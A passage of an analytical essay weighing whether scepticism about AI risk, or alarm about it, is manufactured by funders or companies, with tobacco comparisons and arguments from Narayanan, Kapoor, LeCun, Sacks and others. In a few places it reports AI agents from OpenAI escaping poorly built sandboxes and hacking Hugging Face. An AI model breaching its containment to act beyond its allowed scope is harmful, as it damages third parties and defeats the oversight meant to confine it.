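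In July 2025 an enlarged group of twenty, again led by Bommasani, published a revised case in *Science*. It answered much of the criticism, though it was not framed as a reply. The group said that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty, cited Casper and colleagues on the misuse of evidence-based policy, and listed its members' company ties. It also asked governments to protect outside researchers from legal threats when they test models, and to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public. These requests are in effect process rules. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary for a general audience, stressed one more request, that policymakers help to form a scientific consensus, which would be hard "given the striking divides in the AI community".

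Cigarette companies also asked for more research, but they never asked a government to open their files, so the tobacco comparison is a poor fit for Bommasani's group. It may fit others who use the same slogan. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should not regulate AI in new ways until they understood its "marginal risks", meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him alongside the academics, though they warn readers not to treat everyone who calls for evidence as one camp. As an investor in AI companies, Casado has a clear interest in delaying regulation, but he may also believe his argument.

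### The missing documents

Critics could settle such questions about the tobacco industry because they eventually obtained its internal documents. In the 1990s an anonymous source using the name "Mr. Butts" leaked a set of Brown & Williamson papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of studies in a medical journal, drew on these papers, others obtained from Congress, and those of a former company officer. It called them "our first look at the inner workings" of the business. Lawsuits made far more documents public, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million from tobacco companies.

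The documents showed what the companies believed in private. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo on the coming Surgeon General's report. PBS, which published part of the memo, takes Yeaman to have accepted that the report would very probably show that cigarettes cause cancer. Six years later, the same company's marketers were promoting doubt. A planning document from 1989 shows that the companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that they promoted the codes to head off real regulation and to gain access to governments.

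No comparable archive exists for AI. In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla said they made no claim about intent because no lawsuit had opened the companies' files. One leak, which Reuters reported in 2020, showed that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive subjects. This is evidence that Google managed its image through its research, much as tobacco's lawyers did when they chose which projects to fund. But it doesn't show that executives privately thought AI was dangerous and publicly denied it.

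The missing archive doesn't clear the AI companies. The tobacco campaign was about forty years old before outsiders saw the papers that proved it, and anyone who had demanded such proof in 1970 would have unknowingly helped the industry. But critics in 1970 could compare the industry's claims with a large body of independent research on cancer and see that the claims were false. Critics of AI companies lack such a body of research, and both the companies' motives and the size of the danger are uncertain. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the known leaks are "likely indicative of a much larger volume of suppressed research", they may well be right, but they are inferring the contents of hidden documents from the fact that the documents are hidden. ID's advocates reasoned in a similar way about the silence of biologists.

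Hiscott concedes that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the dangers of what their own companies are making. This has no parallel in tobacco, where no cigarette company of the 1950s took out newspaper advertisements to warn that its product might kill people. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that AI executives play up the risks so that regulators will turn to them for advice. That could be true of some of them. But if a company's denials and its warnings both count as signs of the same scheme, it is hard to think of anything the company could say that would count against the charge.

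A document like Yeaman's would be better evidence than either, but there may never be one. Casper and colleagues quote a guide that warns companies about engineers who email their supervisors about a possible design fault, because an opposing lawyer may read the email aloud in court. A company that follows this advice will leave far fewer written records than Brown & Williamson did, whether or not it has anything to hide. Several of the fifteen rules would counter this by requiring developers to put such concerns in writing.

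## The view that doubt about AI risk is ordinary scientific disagreement

Many experts doubted that AI threatened humanity before anyone had a reason to fund such doubt. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, asked a panel to consider the long-term dangers of AI. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. No government was threatening to regulate AI at the time, so there was no regulation for such doubt to delay.

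*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, quotes the panel. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the danger is grave, and his survey catalogues what he believes the sceptics get wrong. Some of the arguments are about priorities (superintelligence is too far off, or something else matters more). Others are technical (we can always turn it off) or ethical (a superintelligence would be benevolent). A longer survey with nearly the same title (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes they are wrong. But both surveys record what sceptics believed before today's systems existed, so they are a convenient way to check how those beliefs have held up.

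Several have held up badly, including "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans", an entry in the 2021 list. In October 2026, Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, reported that language models "are solving hard problems which humans could not". Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026) reports that a mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next month with Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) identifies the mathematician as Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, and says the hypothesis is widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics.

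Researchers can now test highly capable machines directly, so the objection that safety research is premature has also lost its basis. The computer scientist Michael Littman once compared such research to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars", which was a fair point when nobody could examine such machines. The claim that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away has become hard to defend, although a machine that excels at mathematics need not excel at everything.

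Other objections are unaffected. No theorem shows that a superintelligence would try to preserve itself, or that doing so would be catastrophic. Today's most important sceptics have mostly given up the weaker objections and rely on ones like these.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most influential of the current sceptical cases. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will act on society by itself.

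Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the gap between an invention and its effects. The law review site Jotwell illustrates this gap with an example from legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning the model into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because people have to learn new habits and institutions have to change their rules, and a better model does not remove those obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are well known.

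In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so society has many chances to step in, and the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than people fear. They added that AI can be kept under control without giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

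Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI will diffuse slowly is difficult to test with news of rapid technical progress. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some readers adopted their view, the two told these readers that a weak model was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what would count against the thesis. They do predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

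Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability, so better forecasting than ours is probably possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that better AI will also improve human forecasters. They may be right, but their answer weakens the prediction. A human team that can use any existing AI can hardly fall far behind AI, so a fair test would have to fix the team's tools in advance.

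The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects on different grounds. Theahura thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people do. It could learn a task, on this account, if people were paid to record themselves doing it and the recordings were added to the next round of training. Theahura therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says there is a particular task AI will never manage. This doesn't answer the point about slow institutions, since a drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials. But much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from people learning to use new tools, and there would be less of it in a firm where AI managed other AI.

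They have since changed their position on an important point, whether their framework would survive recursive self-improvement (AI that does the research needed to build better AI). In 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and that their framework would hold even if it happened. In a July 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

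In November the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, who had led the academic statement on evidence-based AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on their agenda. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it can with many proofs, and open-ended work, where it can't. In their first trials, leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". The result applies only to the agents they tested, so they plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer ones.

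In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, raises the same doubt about mathematics. After OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, he wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had published so little about its method that nobody outside the company could tell which.

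### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all".

His main argument is that language models learn from text and so do not understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. At the VivaTech conference in Paris he granted that they are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. He also thinks progress will come gradually and in many fields at once, so no machine will suddenly be in a position to take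 over.

LeCun has had to make exceptions because of AI's mathematical results in 2026. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told journalists in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions because AI is itself software. A system that is original in mathematics and programming but can't do kitchen tasks could still speed up AI research considerably.

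After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at LeCun's former employer Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". According to Imperatrice, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. LeCun presumably meant a general system that learns to drive the way a teenager does, since specialised self-driving cars already exist, and Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers. The joke doesn't really answer Wang's worry, because an AI doesn't need to be able to drive to design a better AI.

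In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames the people in charge. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

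Even if he is right about every detail, his diagnosis could leave a person more worried about AI. Many of the standard warnings are about a machine that does what someone asked in a way nobody wanted. If the best-funded laboratories can't build a sound sandbox for today's agents, their failure is a poor reason to have "zero concerns" about stronger ones. The episode is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents harmed another company while they were supposed to be confined, without anyone having deployed them in the ordinary sense.

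In Seoul, LeCun also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided there are proper safety standards. That condition is close to what many advocates of regulation want.

### Can anyone forecast an unprecedented event?

Other sceptics object to the forecasting and make no claim about what AI will be able to do. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that every doomsday scenario needs "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and collapses if one of them fails. The arithmetic is sound. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each step is likely.

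Yampolskiy replies that there are many routes to a dangerous AI, including design mistakes, bad training data and someone building one on purpose. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 70%. Real routes are not independent, because all of them need a sufficiently capable machine, so the combined figure would fall between 33% and 70%. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about AI, but the example shows that a long chain of conditions is a good reason to doubt a particular story and a weaker reason to doubt the danger in general.

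Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that the published probabilities of existential risk from AI, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, are guesses and that governments should not base policy on them. Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events or by working from an established theory, and astronomers do both for asteroid strikes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters can do neither for human extinction by AI, because it has no similar past events and no established theory.

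The usual answer is that a risk no one can reliably estimate is not necessarily low. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that "hard to predict" does not mean "impossible to prepare for". Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare, through what they call resilience, meaning defences that help society absorb shocks from any source. The two sides disagree over drastic measures, such as a ban on building superintelligence, which are hard to justify without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

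The record of past forecasts is mixed. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the *AI 2027* writers, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections did not happen, while the delusions that chatbots encouraged in some users surprised almost everyone. This should raise confidence in people who predicted that AI would be this capable by now, but lower confidence in any detailed story about how AI ends the world, because such a story depends on how people and governments react.

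Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast needs the same scrutiny. Asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". That may still be fair for most people, but it is hardly fair for mathematicians. It is also doubtful for members of Congress, who have seen bills to ban superintelligence and to require an emergency shutdown for AI systems.

### When does dissent do harm?

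None of these arguments needs a sponsor, but a sponsor could use any of them, so it would help to have a way of telling honest dissent from the manufactured kind. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They accept that criticism usually improves science. But climate scientists had to spend their time answering the same poor objections again and again, and attacks made some of them wary of stating their results plainly. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms the pursuit of knowledge when four conditions hold together:

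1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

A producer risk is the chance that a company loses money because regulators mistake a safe product for a dangerous one. A public risk is the chance that people get hurt because regulators make the opposite mistake. Torsten Wilholt, a philosopher whose work Biddle and Leuschner build on, gives the example of industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics oestrogen. Some of these studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. This made them unlikely to find harm whether or not the chemical was dangerous, which lowered the producer risk but raised the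 public risk.

One can apply these conditions without knowing a scientist's motives. For example, one can examine the choice of rat without knowing why anyone chose it. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, still reject this approach. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they argue that no set of criteria reliably identifies harmful dissenters. Good scientists disagree about their field's standards, and sometimes the dissenter is right that the standards are bad. People also disagree about which consequences are severe and how much risk the public should bear in return for a benefit, and scientists have no special authority to settle these questions of value. Labeling people deniers also does damage, because researchers with legitimate doubts may keep quiet to avoid the label. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather see scientific institutions earn the public's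 trust and see values debated openly.

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey shows that the worry about ordinary disagreement being labelled denial is realistic. It defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and finds this consensus in the AI safety community and in open letters. Most people who work on AI safety chose the job because they think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among all the relevant experts would be, and whether that wider agreement exists is disputed. The survey also lists "Wrong Experts" as a type of sceptic, meaning AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. Hinton and Bengio, who warn about AI risk, made their names in the same research as LeCun, who doubts it, but nobody on Yampolskiy's side calls them the wrong experts.

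Yampolskiy also says that sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings". He uses the word "denial" mainly for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and grants that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker because nobody can test a machine that does not exist. The 2023 survey says at the start that it will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but it later takes the better position that its writers cannot in good faith judge whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

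### The same argument from two speakers

Suppose Narayanan tells a legislature that AI does its harm when people deploy it, so lawmakers should focus on how people use AI and worry less about how fast laboratories develop it. An AI company pays the next witness, an imaginary consultant, to make the same argument.

Biddle and Leuschner's first condition applies equally to both witnesses. If advanced AI is dangerous, wrongly dismissing the danger would do great harm, whoever dismissed it. The fourth condition applies almost equally, because the company gains most from a lack of rules while the public bears most of the ordinary harms. (In the extreme case the company's owners would die with everyone else, which is one way AI differs from tobacco.) Both conditions describe the subject of the dispute, so they can't distinguish between the people in it.

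The second and third conditions can distinguish the two witnesses, but only by what each does with the argument. Narayanan has published it in full, attached predictions to it, tested AI agents and changed his position on recursive self-improvement. He also calls for a broad set of defences against AI risk, so he is not asking the public to carry the whole risk. He takes the argument to a general audience, for instance on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), but public advocacy alone is not a sign of a manufactured controversy. The consultant would meet the second condition by leaving out the part about recursive self-improvement, or by presenting the thesis as what computer scientists generally believe. He would meet the third by using the argument to oppose every rule, including rules on deployment, where the argument implies rules belong.

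But he could instead summarise Narayanan accurately, with all the qualifications, and disclose his own funding. Then he would pass Biddle and Leuschner's conditions as easily as Narayanan does, which seems right. If he hid the payment, the legislature would have a legitimate complaint about him but not about the argument. Narayanan has incentives too, since he and Kapoor are turning the thesis into a book.

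### Why the sponsor does not settle the argument

Asking who benefits does not settle the disagreement, because each side can accuse the other of self-interest. Yampolskiy cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand something if their pay depends on not understanding it. LeCun uses the same reasoning against people who warn about AI. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI executives who make dramatic forecasts "have a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, and he has told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push". But LeCun is also executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to the introduction to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that the company is building an alternative to language models for industry,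 so it stands to gain if customers decide that language models are a dead end.

Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make a speaker's argument wrong. LeCun, the executives and most AI safety researchers all have interests, and they can't all be wrong, because some of them contradict the others. An interest matters when a speaker asks to be trusted. LeCun's judgement that language models will never reach human-level intelligence rests partly on forty years of experience that a listener can't inspect, so his company is a reason to give that judgement somewhat less weight. His company is no reason to discount his point that OpenAI's sandbox leaked, because other people can check it.

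Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on whether its source is disreputable or paid. The 2023 survey includes a complaint by the writer Erik Larson that AI companies neglect fundamental research in favour of practical applications, and cites an article by William Dembski, a leading advocate of ID, on a Discovery Institute website. Dembski's views on evolution have no bearing on whether the complaint is right. The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is right either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the fear of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its survival "a scandal", but submarines also appeared in fiction before they worked properly.

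A campaign can mislead people with only true arguments by choosing which ones they hear. Suppose ten sound studies examine a product, and seven find that it is dangerous while three find nothing. An advocate who describes the three accurately and never mentions the seven tells no lies but leaves the audience with the wrong idea. The tobacco companies' research on other causes of lung disease worked this way. The right response is to tell the audience about the other seven studies, rather than trying to refute the three, which are sound, or ignoring them because of who cited them.

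## The view that alarm about AI risk is the manufactured part

Some people agree that somebody is manufacturing public opinion about AI, but think the fear is the manufactured part. Two groups with very different politics hold this view. Allies of President Trump, many of them technology investors, say that a few rich donors paid for the alarm. Critics of the industry, many of them on the left, say that AI companies spread it themselves, because talk of a distant catastrophe attracts investors and draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

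### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused Americans' distrust of AI. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

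His account of the funding relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. Weiss-Blatt has spent years listing the organisations that promote strict regulation of advanced AI, or a halt to it, and her map of the "AI existential risk ecosystem" has hundreds of entries. She traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the non-profit work on AI risk. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022 and was later convicted of fraud. By her count these donors have spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now called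 Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

The case doesn't require a secret plot, because a student who worries about AI can win a fellowship, join a think tank and then advise a senator, with the same few donors paying at every stage. The senator may then hear the same advice from several organisations and take it for independent agreement. Müller and Spielkamp give an example in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit whose politics are far from Sacks's. They report that an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich went on to be one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*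 describes a wider pattern of such influence and cites Weiss-Blatt. This doesn't show that the fellow changed Heinrich's mind, but agreement among a hundred groups is weaker evidence when they share one main funder.

The $1 billion is harder to interpret than Sacks suggests, because it covers money for studying the risk as well as publicising it. Müller and Spielkamp put Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at $336 million. A grant to test whether a model deceives its users is not propaganda unless somebody rigs the test. The number of groups is no easier to interpret, because the map includes university laboratories and blogs alongside lobbying organisations. Roytburg notes that the groups use similar language without necessarily coordinating.

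A *New York Post* article by Lydia Moynihan, reposted on Bubbles, gives larger figures. It cites a report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says that donors around Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. But Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so the totals don't show how much of the money is for AI.

Another conservative version of this view is about staff more than money. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that people who used to work against online disinformation, work the foundation regards as censorship, have moved into AI safety and again present themselves as neutral experts. One of its targets is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whose chief executive it criticises for supporting open borders. That opinion has no bearing on whether METR tests models competently.

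The weakest part of Sacks's argument is the link between the money and public opinion. China and the United States differ in many ways besides donations to AI safety groups, including who controls the press. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little, or compare American opinion before and after the money arrived.

Weiss-Blatt's own reporting also counts against Sacks. One issue of her newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, discusses a study under the heading "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". If the warnings failed, they can't explain why Americans distrust AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about risks such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Transformer's *The AI safety movement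 needs normies* likewise lists job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's main concerns. Worry about extinction has since become more common, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, but that was ten months after Sacks made his claim about the cause of the distrust.

### The charge of regulatory capture

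Sacks had made a different accusation a month earlier, on 14 October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interest, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. 404 Media quotes Clark as calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urging companies to be open about what they build.

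A law requiring every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on safety reports would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but a start-up may have to close. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, applies this reasoning to Anthropic and its chief executive. Doescher argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its extraordinary rate, the company must keep more competitors out of a market that only a few firms now control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei had again asked the federal government to impose his own proposals on every leading AI company, and that people outside Anthropic had received them coldly.

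Some people who favour regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a long rebuttal. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though his firm has invested in it. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that Sacks himself has extensive AI investments and has steered federal policy to the industry's benefit.

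The content of the rules is better evidence than either man's character. If Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, we would expect it to support laws that apply to them. SB 53, the California law it backed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with what Sacks said. This doesn't fully refute the charge, because rules could also hamper a large competitor or firms that publish their models for anyone to run, and a company that regulators consult has an advantage even if the rules are fair.

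### Trump's "hoax"

Trump adopted his allies' view in September 2026. Amodei had just published an essay asking for slower AI development, partly because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. According to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), Trump posted on 14 September that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the week before that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

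Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticise their business sense, but the question is a problem for Sacks, because the leaders can't be asking for rules in order to make money if those rules would bankrupt their companies.

By November Trump's position had softened. He told CBS that AI's risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reports that he was open to working on safeguards with Democrats. Ten days later, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he told a summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management,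 but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

A danger that needs careful management is not a hoax. Trump didn't say he now believed AI could escape human control, and he may not believe it. But someone who accepts some guardrails and rejects others is arguing about how large a risk is and what to do about it, not whether conspirators made it up.

### The tobacco method in reverse

Critics on the other side begin with the cigarette companies, which asked for more research so that a present danger would look uncertain. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies do the reverse, talking up a future danger so that present ones look small. Technology companies still use the tobacco industry's method for other products. In a recent trial over addictive design, for example, experts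 for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies was too weak. But Kayser-Bril finds no precedent for an industry that advertises its product as a threat to civilisation, since even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI listed proven harms and did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well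 the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned it in a secret meeting.

The sequence is suggestive, but officials may have started to worry about more capable AI because they had just seen ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022. Both warnings also came from non-profits rather than the companies. The Future of Life Institute published the call for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety organised the later warning about extinction. Kayser-Bril attributes the later warning to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who did sign it, but so did hundreds of academics.

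The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, has promoted a similar argument since 2023, when it republished part of an editorial from the journal *Nature*. The editorial says that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that executives dominate the discussion, and quotes Amba Kak, the institute's director, as saying that the industry's open letters are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Someone who studies how an algorithm rejects loan applications then no longer counts as an expert on AI risk, because the risk in question is extinction.

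Müller and Spielkamp explain why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. If AI stays under control, the company has lost nothing by worrying about it. If AI escapes control and kills everyone, the company's profits no longer matter. Either way, the worry doesn't hurt investors today, whereas a rule against emotional manipulation by chatbots might. Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a policy has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, its expected value is ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive now and outweighs any present harm. But the 1% is a guess, a complaint Narayanan and Kapoor also make about such figures. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a method that lets those risks override everything else.

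Their point about investors holds only if worry about extinction leads to nothing more than research. A pause in building larger models would immediately cost the companies money. ABC News reported that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because slower development could mean less demand for chips and data centres.

*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026), an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, traces AI companies' warnings to an old sales technique. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to start a rival computer company, complained that IBM's salesmen spread "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" among customers considering his machines. In the 1990s the owner of DR-DOS, a competitor to Microsoft's operating system, accused Microsoft of the same thing, and Microsoft later settled for an estimated $275 million. Kherroubi Garcia thinks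 AI companies have adapted the technique by spreading fear about their own products, in order to convince people that only the company that made a dangerous product can be trusted to manage it. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and in April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

The comparison with IBM is weaker than it looks, because IBM frightened customers away from its competitors' computers, and it is less obvious how a company profits by frightening customers away from its own products. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 now looks exaggerated, since the company published the full model nine months later and no disaster followed. The fear of AI-run cyberattacks looks better founded, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company three months after Anthropic's announcement.

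The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points to Anthropic's fundraising. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the catastrophic risks of AI, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors rarely decide on $30 billion in seventeen days, so the essay probably didn't cause the investment. But the investment does show that such warnings don't scare investors off. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to overturn civilisation is also a forecast that it will be very powerful.

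### Who gave the warnings, and when

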